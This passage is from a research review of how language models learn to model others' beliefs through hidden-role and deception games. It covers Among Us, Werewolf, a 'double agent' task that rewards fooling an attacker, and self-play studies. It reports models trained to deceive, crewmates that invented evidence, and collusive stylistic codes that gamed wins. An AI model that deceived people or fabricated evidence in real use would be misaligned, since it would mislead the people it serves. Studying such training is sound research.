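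Suppose the observer expects a red soldier to shoot east 60% of the time and an unknown soldier to do so 30% of the time. Shooting east then doubles the probability the observer assigns to the soldier being red, and red receives a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69 before scaling. If the observer expects a red soldier to walk away 10% of the time and an unknown soldier 30%, walking away cuts that probability to a third, and red receives a reward of log 3 ≈ 1.10 before scaling. Red gains little from trying to mislead an observer who already knows its role, because that observer's belief will barely change.

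When red trained with the bonus, blue soldiers assigned players' true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 without it. Knowing only how many players are on each team gives 0.659, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deception left blue worse off than if it had observed nothing. But each figure comes from four training runs and has a margin of error of 0.07 or 0.08, so these differences could be due to chance. With the bonus, red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, but red still usually lost, which scores −10.

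Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, either because deception was worth little in this scenario or because it was too hard to discover. The neutral green soldier did learn to disguise its role, although it never received the bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. If so, green learned to deceive because it was in danger of being mistaken for an enemy, even though it had no rival of its own.

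The bonus was based on an estimate of what others believed about red. Only the separate network made this estimate, and the researchers discarded that network after training, so the red soldier itself may have learned only which actions look innocent.

### Listening and speaking in Among Us

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward for winning with rewards for both reading and influencing other players. In its version of Among Us, four crewmates and an impostor move around a small grid of rooms and see only what happens in the room they are in. After somebody reports a body, each player speaks twice and then votes. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model plays each role.

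The researchers started with plain reinforcement learning that rewarded crewmates for winning and completing tasks. They then added two training signals, both based on asking every crewmate whom it would vote for, before the discussion and after each message.

1. The listening signal trains a crewmate to name the true impostor. If it gives the impostor probability *p*, its loss is −log *p*. Raising *p* from 0.25 to 0.8 lowers the loss from about 1.39 to 0.22.
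2. The speaking signal rewards a crewmate for changing its teammates' minds. Let *B* be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true impostor. After each message, the speaker earns the change in *B*. If three crewmates start at 1/3 each and a message moves them to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, *B* rises from 1 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.5.

In training, the impostor's speaking reward has the opposite sign from the crewmates', so the impostor earns reward for making crewmates less sure of the truth.

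Untrained crewmates won less than 20% of games, even with a 7-billion-parameter model. Plain reinforcement learning made the small model significantly better than this larger one. Adding the listening signal raised the win rate much further, and the speaking signal added a little more. With both signals, crewmates won twice as often as with plain reinforcement learning.

The crewmates trained by plain reinforcement learning still struggled to identify the impostor. Sarkar and colleagues started one such training run from a model that had already learned to do this. The reward for winning improved the model's play but quickly erased this ability, and it voted for every player with equal probability. The researchers point out that a crewmate can lose after voting correctly, or win after voting wrongly because the others voted correctly. A crewmate can also win by completing tasks, which bring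 their own rewards.

When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes found a way to win without any inference. They stayed silent during the discussion and voted for whoever spoke, which was the impostor. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the impostor learned the trick or if a crewmate had not learned it. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate fixed during training. Teams in Hanabi develop similarly arbitrary codes, but here the code also identified an opponent.

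The trained crewmates accused suspects and cited what they had seen, but they also invented evidence. The speaking signal encourages this because it rewards crewmates for messages that make others suspect the real impostor, whether or not the messages are true. Impostors trained in response learned to accuse crewmates in the crewmates' own style, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. After several rounds of this training, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games.

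### Language models that train on Werewolf

Language models playing Werewolf have little evidence beyond what players say and how they vote, because they can't check players' claims against a map.

The earlier systems combined a language model with a separate method for choosing strategies. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), a language model suggests actions and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses among them, which corrects for the language model's biases. These agents had the highest win rates as both villagers and werewolves in a tournament against four earlier kinds of agents. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) instead alternates between optimizing abstract strategies and fine-tuning the language model.

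*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) points out that this line of work mainly judges agents by whether they win. It instead measures how an accusation changes an observer's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused, a more direct way to study influence.

Two recent studies disagree about what a language model can learn from wins and losses alone. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained one player at a time among fixed language models, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, the win rate peaked at about 88% during training but ended near 38%. In Avalon, it rose from about 23% to 39%. The final rate was highest in Secret Hitler, at 63%, but the average over all of training was 61%, so the agent may not have improved much.

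Zhang and colleagues then rewarded models directly for naming hidden roles from game transcripts. One model's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. It improved more when it had more evidence. Training raised its 0-to-1 score for identifying werewolves from 0.42 to 0.53 after one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 after three. Several other models also improved, but the preprint is unfinished, since it describes one of its Avalon curves as a placeholder.

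He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success with the reward for winning. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate players from 292 won games. They then trained it on wins and losses in Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, adding only a penalty for badly formatted actions. Its win rate in these games against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, rose from 57% to 81%. When it played for the majority, the share of its side's votes cast against a hidden player rose from 63% to 82%.

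No reward in the second stage depended on naming a role, so this result is the strongest evidence from these studies that competition for wins can teach agents to identify hidden players. Imitation may have given the model basic skills to build on. He and colleagues also played each starting arrangement of roles eight times and compared the results, which reduces the effect of lucky role assignments. They did not test whether imitation or the repeated games explain why their results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues.

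Voting may also have improved because teammates talked alike. In the tests, one trained model controlled every player on its team, so players could recognize an outsider by style, much as the silent crewmates did. He and colleagues report that longer training produced formulaic messages and rigid habits. Testing the model with unfamiliar teammates would show how much of the improvement depends on playing with copies of itself.

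The trained model also learned more about finding hidden players than about hiding. The table shows its win rates in six games, including three it had not trained on.

| Side | Opponent | Before win–loss training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B (training opponent) | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B (new opponent) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B (training opponent) | 51.9% | 74.4% |
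| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B (new opponent) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model improved about equally against both opponents as a majority player, but as a hidden player it improved greatly against Gemma and not at all against the new opponent. It seems to have learned what Gemma in particular fails to notice. Its gains in unfamiliar games were also unreliable. In a repeat of the training, its win rate in those games rose to 51.4% and then fell to 38.1%, slightly below where it started.

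### The MindGames arena

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a 2025 competition that tested many more designs, with 944 agents submitted by 76 teams. One track used Secret Mafia, in which two Mafia members face two ordinary villagers, a doctor who can protect players and a detective who can investigate them. The other track used three games without hidden roles: a contest to allocate troops, a three-player prisoner's dilemma and the word game Codenames.

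Many of the best systems relied on scaffolding, software that organizes the language model's work. In the Secret Mafia division with no limit on model size, the top three systems all kept a record of the game and forced the model's output into a fixed format. None of the three was trained on the game. Some teams' software also helped conceal roles by keeping the model's private reasoning out of its public messages, because Mafia players had been accidentally giving away their teammates.

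When one team added a scaffolding module for memory and deduction, its agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The same design won 45% of games after the team trained the underlying model on examples from a stronger model. Other teams found that their trained agents had learned to exploit particular opponents, as He and colleagues' hidden players seem to have done.

The Secret Mafia rankings are weak evidence of social reasoning, because an agent could climb them by following the rules while others broke them. Players made errors in 444 of the 882 games in the final stage. Most were invalid moves, and in 45 games a player tried to protect somebody who was already out. The top-ranked agent among the smaller models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made them in 129, and an opponent's error ended 61 of those games. Games that errors cut short lasted fewer than three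 turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve.

The game also favored the Mafia. One team raised its win rate as villagers from 16% to 60%, while its Mafia players won 88% to 96% of their games. Yet several teams reported that their models tended to avoid outright lies when playing for the Mafia.

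## Does adversarial training improve theory of mind in language models?

Rewarding language models for winning hidden-role games taught some to identify hidden players and made others worse at identifying them. But winning those games also takes other skills. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) designed a task in *Playing Along* that a language model can win only by misleading an opponent, and they measured how often the model succeeded separately from how often it knew what the opponent believed.

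### The double agent

One model, the defender, is told where a person works. Diana, for example, belongs to the Operations division, the Support department and the Escalation team. Another model, the attacker, tries to find this out. Both are told which divisions, departments and teams exist. At the start, the attacker has no information about Diana, only her division, or both her division and department. The defender isn't told which of these the attacker has.

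The defender wins if the attacker ends the conversation confident of a wrong answer, without having learned anything true that it didn't already know. The best lie therefore depends on what the attacker knows:

- If the attacker knows nothing, the defender can place Diana in another division. Confirming Operations would give away part of the secret.
- If the attacker knows the division, it will notice a lie about it. The defender should confirm Operations and lie about the department.
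- If the attacker also knows the department, the defender can lie only about the team.

The attacker keeps a trust score that starts at 5 and falls when the defender is evasive or contradicts something the attacker knows. If the score reaches zero, the attacker ends the conversation and the defender loses, so the defender can't win by refusing to answer either.

Before each reply, the defender writes private notes on what it thinks the attacker believes and how much the attacker trusts it. If the attacker has accepted the lie that Diana works in Logistics, the notes should say that the attacker believes this. Recording that belief is belief tracking, the fourth rung of the seeker's ladder.

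### Two rewards

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, as the defender. They used two rewards, each worth 1 or 0 at the end of a conversation. The defender earned the fooling reward by winning and the theory-of-mind reward by correctly identifying what the attacker had known at the start. To score the theory-of-mind reward, a language model extracted the defender's estimate from its notes and the conversation, and a second step compared that estimate with what the attacker had actually known.

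The training algorithm was Dr. GRPO, short for "Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right". For each of 225 training scenarios, the defender held eight conversations. The algorithm compared each conversation's reward *R* with the average of the eight:

*A* = *R* − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*₈).

If two of the eight conversations fooled the attacker, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes get *A* = 0.75 and the six failures get *A* = −0.25. The algorithm makes the text from the successful conversations more likely and the text from the others less likely. Dr. GRPO omits the original GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The defender's notes are part of the text it generates, so the fooling reward can change them even though that reward doesn't depend on whether the notes are correct.

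The table shows results from 75 new scenarios, with two conversations in each. Hard cases are those where the attacker already knew something. Initial-knowledge accuracy, which Xiao and colleagues call trajectory-level accuracy, is how often the defender identified what the attacker knew at the start. Stepwise accuracy is the share of turns on which the defender's notes matched the attacker's current beliefs. Qwen's figures are averages over three runs.

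| Defender | Fooling, hard cases | Fooling, all cases | Initial-knowledge accuracy | Stepwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted only | 13.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, fooling reward | 34.4% | 46.7% | 49.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, theory-of-mind reward | 40.6% | 43.6% | 53.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen, both rewards | 42.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted only | 26.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% | 49.9% |
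| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted only | 34.4% | 57.8% | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Rewarding models only for fooling improved both measures of theory of mind, and rewarding them only for theory of mind tripled their success rate at fooling in hard cases. The paper's introduction reports that the fooling reward raised theory of mind from 13% to 35%. Those figures match neither accuracy measure but are close to the rise in hard-case fooling from 13.2% to 34.4%, so they are probably a mistake.

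Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with another model, Ministral-3-14B. The fooling reward raised its initial-knowledge accuracy from 42.0% to 60.7%, although the training was less stable and needed extra rewards for short and correctly formatted replies. Fine-tuning Qwen on its own successful conversations did not improve its performance. Most of those successes probably came from easy cases, where an immediate lie works and the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker believes.

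These results are good evidence that a reward for beating an opponent can improve a language model's estimates of what that opponent knows. But the theory-of-mind reward, which doesn't depend on winning, did slightly better on both accuracy measures.

### Inferring or asking?

The defender knows the whole truth about Diana, and the attacker always starts out knowing the first zero, one or two levels of it. These three cases are about equally common, so a defender that always assumed the attacker knew nothing would be right about a third of the time. The prompted Qwen scored 36.0%, hardly better than that. After training with the fooling reward, it was still wrong in about half of all conversations.

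Some of the improvement probably came from the defender asking questions. The attacker's instructions allow it to reveal one piece of what it knows if the defender asks and the attacker's trust is still high. In one published conversation, the defender asks what the attacker knows about Chloe's role. The attacker replies that she is in Quantum Systems, and the defender wins by inventing a department and team within that division. Training with the fooling reward also lengthened the average conversation from 3.1 to 4.0 turns, which gave the defender more time to find out what the attacker knew.

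Xiao and colleagues count asking questions as part of the skill, since a good reasoner should look for information and test its guesses. But a defender that asks and remembers the answer has not necessarily become better at inferring beliefs from indirect evidence. Researchers could separate these two skills by giving the trained and untrained models the same recorded conversations and asking both what the attacker knew.

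The overall fooling rates also suggest a shift toward asking first. About two-thirds of the test scenarios were hard, so the prompted Qwen's success rate *e* in easy cases follows from

36.0 ≈ ⅔ × 13.2 + ⅓ × *e*,

which gives *e* ≈ 82%. The same calculation gives only about 50% for the defender trained with the theory-of-mind reward. It had become much better at fooling attackers that knew something and much worse at fooling attackers that knew nothing, perhaps because its questions used up their trust.

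Stepwise accuracy can also rise because the defender chooses better lies, even if it gets no better at noticing disbelief. When a lie succeeds, the attacker believes what the defender has just told it, so a defender that always assumes its lies have worked will be right more often if more of them succeed. In one published failure, the defender assumes that an attacker believes it even though the attacker has already caught it lying.

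The notes also limit what the experiment can show about competition. Every defender had to write a belief estimate on every turn, so the fooling reward improved a step that the researchers had already built in. When they retrained Qwen without the strategic advice in its instructions, the fooling reward still raised initial-knowledge accuracy from 26.0% to 39.3%. But the defender still had to write the notes, so this result doesn't show whether it would form such estimates without being asked to.

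### An opponent that doesn't learn

The attacker was Gemini 3 Flash, a fixed language model that followed written instructions and never adapted to the defender's tricks. The training was therefore adversarial only in the sense that the defender faced an opponent. Xiao and colleagues leave training both sides together to future work.

The defenders were tested against three attackers with different instructions. The cross-examiner asks about the same fact from several angles. The deception-aware attacker has a list of tricks that defenders use. The bluffer has the same list and also pretends to know things it doesn't. The table shows initial-knowledge accuracy.

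| Defender | Usual attacker | Cross-examiner | Deception-aware | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 36.0% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 22.7% |
| Fooling reward | 49.0% | 56.0% | 52.7% | 34.7% |
| Theory-of-mind reward | 53.3% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 32.7% |
| Both rewards | 58.7% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 28.7% |
| Both rewards, trained against the bluffer | 50.0% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 25.3% |

The improvement carried over to the cross-examiner and the deception-aware attacker, so the defenders had learned more than the habits of one opponent. However, all four attackers used the same underlying model and shared most of their instructions. Against the bluffer, accuracy fell to about what always guessing the same answer would achieve, or lower. This is consistent with the defenders relying heavily on attackers' claims about what they knew.

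The last row suggests that a more cunning opponent, one that disguises what it knows, can be harder to learn from, although this result comes from a single trained defender. Training against the bluffer raised the defender's hard-case fooling rate against it from 19.8% to 34.4%. But the defender's accuracy in estimating what the bluffer knew rose only from 22.7% to 25.3%, even though one of its two rewards was for accuracy. It also estimated the bluffer's knowledge less accurately than the defenders trained against the usual attacker did.

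### Are better beliefs the reason for the wins?

Defenders with higher initial-knowledge accuracy generally fooled attackers more often in hard cases, with an average correlation of 0.92. Much of this may reflect the gap between trained and untrained models. When the three Qwen defenders trained against the usual attacker faced the cross-examiner, the less accurate ones fooled it more often. The defender trained with the theory-of-mind reward was the least accurate and fooled it the most, though its lead was only a few conversations.

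Xiao and colleagues got better evidence by telling the prompted Qwen what the attacker knew at the start and changing nothing else. Qwen then fooled the attacker in 59.4% of hard cases, up from 16.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's overall rate rose from 58.7% to 99.3%. Correct beliefs about the attacker are therefore very useful in this task, as they were for GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek. But Qwen still failed in about 40% of hard cases even when told what the attacker knew, so it also had trouble acting on that knowledge.

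Training can also affect a defender's knowledge of the attacker's beliefs differently from its ability to exploit them. After 50% more training with the theory-of-mind reward, the defender did little but ask questions. Its overall fooling rate fell to 26.0%, below the 36.0% it achieved with prompting alone, while its initial-knowledge accuracy was 50.7%.

The study had no cooperative version, in which the defender would be rewarded for helping a partner with incomplete knowledge. That task would also give the defender a reason to find out what the partner knew, since explaining something well requires knowing what the listener is missing. The experiment therefore can't show that an opponent teaches theory of mind better than a partner does.

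### Self-play on zero-sum games

An opponent that improves during training would match Humphrey's ratchet more closely. An early attempt with language models was SPAG (Cheng et al., *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, 2024). It used Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which one player knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it unwittingly, while the other tries to guess it. The game gives both players reason to think about each other, but the benefit Cheng and colleagues claimed was for reasoning in general.

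*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. A single language model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move.

In Kuhn poker, the player who goes first loses on average even with perfect play. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average *b* of the reward *R* for each side of each game and trained the model on *R* − *b*, so that it wasn't penalized for going first. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

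The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. Self-play on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, also helped less than self-play. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores leveled off. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to exploit a single unchanging opponent.

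To find out what had transferred, the researchers had another language model look for patterns of reasoning in the games and in the answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics answers. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games and 28% of mathematics answers. Both are useful for playing a poker hand, but neither requires a model of another player.

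None of the tests measured theory of mind directly. The closest was probably Truth and Deception, a game that the models had not trained on. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original model won 49.6% of games, and a version trained only on Kuhn poker won 81.6%. That improvement may not come from learning to bluff, because a version trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe, where nothing is hidden, won 79.9%. The Tic-Tac-Toe version also did slightly better than the poker version when the single-game specialists played each other. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 75.5% without any self-play.

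Most of the improvement could therefore have come from following instructions and reasoning more carefully. The results for Pig Dice support this explanation. The original model won 0.2% of games and all the specialists won more than 97%, so the original may have had trouble with the basic mechanics of playing.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on more games would help. They had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games, including betting games with hidden cards and negotiations with private valuations. To check each game, they had a second model write it independently and compared the outcomes. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, and afterwards improved it through self-play.

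Li and colleagues trained a model to imitate a larger model's reasoning in games, which raised its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play added another 2.4 points. Imitating the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems, without games, reached 60.8%. When they removed the written reasoning from the game data, the average fell to 28.8%, well below the model's starting score. So the benefit came mainly from examples of careful reasoning, and competition contributed a small part.

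These self-play studies tested models on mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects. One benchmark, Web of Lies, involves working out who is telling the truth, but it is a logic puzzle that doesn't require tracking anyone's beliefs. The studies therefore don't show whether training against an improving opponent improves a language model's theory of mind.

### Training with mixed motives

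Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToMPO*, trained a language model on games in which players can gain by working together. ToMPO stands for "Theory of Mind Policy Optimization". In one game, players form groups and then decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. If *n* players contribute *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, player *i* receives

*r*(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n* − *x*ᵢ.

Suppose *r* = 1.5 and a group has three members. If all contribute 1, each gains 0.5. If one contributes nothing, that player gains 1 and the other two gain nothing. Players therefore benefit from knowing who is likely to contribute before they choose a group. In the other game, players choose whom to link with and how much effort to invest, and linked players benefit from each other's effort.

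Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate the effort choices of o3, a stronger language model. It then practiced choosing links, with rewards for giving a valid answer and for matching o3's choices. The algorithm also measured how much each choice would change the network that o3 players had formed. The model earned no reward for its own payoff or for predicting what another player would do.

Zhang and colleagues measured whether the model followed the rules, how close its effort was to the level that would benefit it most, and how much the whole group earned. In the shared-fund game, the group earned 0.25 per round with their method and 0.11 with standard GRPO. But in three of the four test settings, the score for choosing effort well was zero. They did not test whether the model knew what other players believed or intended, so despite its name, the study doesn't report a gain in theory of mind.

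ToMPO also can't serve as the cooperative counterpart to the double-agent experiment. The models, games and rewards all differ, and a model could raise its group's earnings by copying o3's links, without any insight into the other players. Xiao and colleagues' accuracy measures would be easier to use in a cooperative task than ToMPO's, because they compare what a model writes about its partner with what the partner knows.

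## Do better players track beliefs or exploit patterns?

The attacker in the double-agent game was a language model, and nobody can calculate exactly what a language model believes. Xie and colleagues built their hide-and-seek game around opponents whose beliefs can be calculated exactly, because they are small programs. Some follow habits, such as the stay-or-move strategy. Others keep a running estimate of what the language model they play against will do next. The simplest of these, ToM0, learns how often the model goes to each place. ToM1 and ToM2 also treat the model as a player that is learning about them.

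In every round, the researchers can therefore look up two numbers. One is *b*, the probability that the opponent gives to the model choosing the shed. The other is *q*, the probability that the opponent will choose the shed itself. The model sees neither. It has only the rules and the history of the match, and a player that models its opponent should get from there to a payoff in four steps:

1. It uses the history to forecast *q*.
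2. It works out the best response. A seeker should choose the shed if its forecast is above 1/2, and a hider should choose the wood.
3. It makes that choice.
4. The two players' choices determine the payoff and become part of the history.

Payoff is a poor measure of forecast accuracy. Suppose *q*, the probability that the hider is in the shed, is 0.55. A seeker that forecasts 0.51 and one that forecasts 0.95 both go to the shed and earn the same payoff, but their squared errors are 0.0016 and 0.16. A player that always forecasts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0025, so it is more accurate than the second seeker without knowing anything about the opponent.

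### Higher scores without better beliefs

The model that Xie and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well when hiding from the stay-or-move player as when seeking it. The table shows the model's average score over 20 matches of 50 rounds.

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Stay-or-move program | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Random program with a fixed bias | +8.5 | +8.9 |
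| ToM0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Choosing by coin toss would average zero in every row. The trained model did no better than that against the programs that form beliefs about it, and did worse against GPT-5.4. A score of −17.5 means it won only about a third of the rounds, so its choices must have been regular enough to exploit.

The model practiced on recorded matches against six programs, including the stay-or-move player. Nearly all of its reward depended on first predicting the opponent's move correctly, and payoff was not rewarded directly. Even so, the model mainly learned to beat the most predictable program. Between the versions saved at 100 and 600 updates, the hider's score rose from +25.1 to +33.4 against the stay-or-move player but fell from −7.3 to −17.5 against GPT-5.4.

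Fine-tuning on examples of good replies also raised scores. Against ToM2, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had averaged −13.5 as seeker scored +2.3 after fine-tuning, and its average as hider rose from −14.4 to −1.2. But a model can get from −14 to about zero just by becoming less predictable, without predicting its opponent any better. Xie and colleagues tested a related version, fine-tuned to write out a prediction before choosing, on six recorded histories. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs had a squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for a constant guess. Its forecasts of the opponent's next action had improved but were still much worse than a constant guess.

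The researchers then trained Qwen on the correct values of *q*. When the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, the squared error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the constant's 0.059. On a fresh set of matches, deleting that description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. The model had learned to forecast opponents that were described to it, but was much worse at working out from the history which kind it faced. Leaving the description out of half the training examples cut the error on prompts without it by about a third, compared with the same amount of training that always included it. However, forecasts for ToM0 got worse, and those for ToM2 were not reliably better than the constant.

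A model can also reason consistently from a bad forecast. In one run, the model's stated prediction, best response and final choice agreed more than 99% of the time, but its predictions were worse than a constant guess, and it lost about four points per match.

### Using a belief is easier than inferring it

GPT-5.4 had the opposite strengths from a player that wins by habit. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact rules for updating beliefs, it calculated *q* to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. It also chose the best action much more often when told the correct value of *b*. Beliefs copied from other matches gave significantly worse results, so the improvement depended on the beliefs being correct, not just on having an extra number in the prompt.

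But using *b* takes little reasoning. A hider that expects the seeker at the shed will go to the wood, and a seeker that expects the hider at the shed will go there. In both cases, the model should do the opposite of what its opponent expects. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple rule could explain the result.

The hard part was estimating *b* from the history. GPT-5.4's reports had a squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess, and asking it to report *b* before forecasting did not reliably improve the forecast. GPT-5.4 may still have learned something about its opponents. Their beliefs usually stayed fairly close to 50–50, so a report that leaned the right way but too far could have a larger error than the constant guess and still point to the right action.

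### Literal and functional theory of mind

GPT-5.4 chose well once it had the right belief. Other models have shown the reverse problem, predicting an opponent accurately and then ignoring the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behavior *literal* theory of mind. This includes answering questions about what somebody believes, as most tests for language models require. *Functional* theory of mind is the ability to adapt to a particular partner during an interaction. They measure it by regret, the total difference between what the best response to that partner would have earned and what the model did earn:

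regret = (*r*₁\* − *r*₁) + … + (*r*\_T\* − *r*\_T),

where *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t*, *r*ₜ\* is the reward from the best response, and *T* is the number of rounds.

The simplest test was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so a player that chooses at random has a regret of about 1 per round. The table compares the regret of each player's actual choices with the regret it would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

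| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round, actual choices | Regret per round, acting on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted that the opponent would play rock again but still chose about equally among the three moves. That is the equilibrium strategy, which only breaks even on average, even against an opponent this predictable. Mixtral had a similar gap between its predictions and its moves in a coordination game and in the prisoner's dilemma, so the cause was not a reluctance to compete.

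The DeepSeek model, which had been trained to reason step by step, beat the repetitive opponent while predicting its moves far less accurately than the other models did. Adapting successfully therefore didn't depend on being able to state a correct prediction. Against an opponent that reacted to the DeepSeek model's moves, the model's regret was 0.91, close to that of random play.

The functional test is too easy to pass under the usual definition of theory of mind. The simple learning program does very well with only a table of which moves have earned rewards and no representation of beliefs or goals. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves, not by how an agent solves it. Low regret on this test is therefore not evidence that an agent models other minds. High regret combined with accurate predictions is more informative, because it shows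 that a model can predict another player correctly and still fail to act on those predictions.

*EnactToM* (2026) reports a similar gap with more capable models. On its hard tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45.0% on questions about beliefs, but none could reliably complete a task that depended on those beliefs. Completing a task also requires planning and coordination, so some of the failures may have come from those demands rather than from a failure to use beliefs.

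### When a wrong belief costs nothing

Whether a player needs to identify its opponent depends on the game. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. They cut off its written reasoning after each sentence and measured which strategy it attributed to its opponent and whether it would defect.

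The model's guess about its opponent tended to change before its intended move did. This suggests that the guess influenced the move, although timing alone doesn't prove it. Steering the decoded beliefs had only weak effects, which gave less evidence of such influence.

The model identified a random opponent only 26% of the time, yet it gave the best action a probability of 87%. Defecting is the best response to a player that ignores what others do, and the model also tended to defect when its prediction of the opponent's type was uncertain. Against tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation, wrong guesses hurt the model's score. The model misidentified tit-for-tat in almost half of the rounds, usually as a player that always defects, and then defected itself.

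Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because the model saw only the last ten rounds and the two strategies look identical after a run of mutual defection. But in 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that it got wrong, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

A test of belief tracking needs opponents for which different beliefs call for different actions. Otherwise, a player that uses one good default against every opponent will appear to track beliefs.

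### Training on questions about beliefs

If winning is such an indirect way to teach belief tracking, a designer might reward correct answers about beliefs instead. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. They used reinforcement learning on three sets of questions:

- HiToM has stories built from templates, in which characters move objects and leave rooms. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks an object is. A fourth-order question asks where Anne thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks it is.
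- FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss information.
- ExploreToM has stories that a program designed to be difficult for language models.

The researchers trained one model on each of the seven possible combinations of datasets, using 900 examples from each dataset. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. Scores rose sharply on the kinds of questions used in training. Training on FANToM alone raised accuracy on FANToM from 27.0% to 91.5%, and training on HiToM alone raised accuracy on HiToM from 44.4% to 82.9%.

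Almost none of this transferred. On OpenToM, stories that none of the models had trained on, the untrained model scored 59.2% when it reasoned step by step, and the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. The models trained on FANToM did no better on the same kind of conversations when they had to list everyone who knew a fact instead of answering yes or no. A model that had learned to keep track of who knows what should have been able to answer both kinds of question.

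The results on HiToM suggest what the models had learned instead.

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Fourth-order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First- to third-order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

Questions with more layers of belief should be harder, and they mostly were for the untrained model. After training, they became easier. The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which it was not trained on, and the model trained only on fourth-order questions became much worse at the simplest kind. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models found a regularity in the templates that is more useful at higher orders. They did not identify this regularity, but better reasoning about beliefs would be a difficult way to explain these results.

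The study used one small model that never faced an opponent, so it does not test competition. It does show that a large gain in accuracy can come from the format of a test. A reward for fooling an attacker also improved a model's belief reports, and testing that model on questions from an unrelated source would help show how broad the improvement is.

### Forgetting what Eve doesn't know

The word game Decrypto tests playing strength and reasoning about beliefs in the same setting. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code and gives a hint for the keyword that each digit refers to. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both try to guess the code, which the players then reveal. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she can see which earlier hints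 went with each digit. She wins if she guesses correctly twice or Bob guesses wrong twice.

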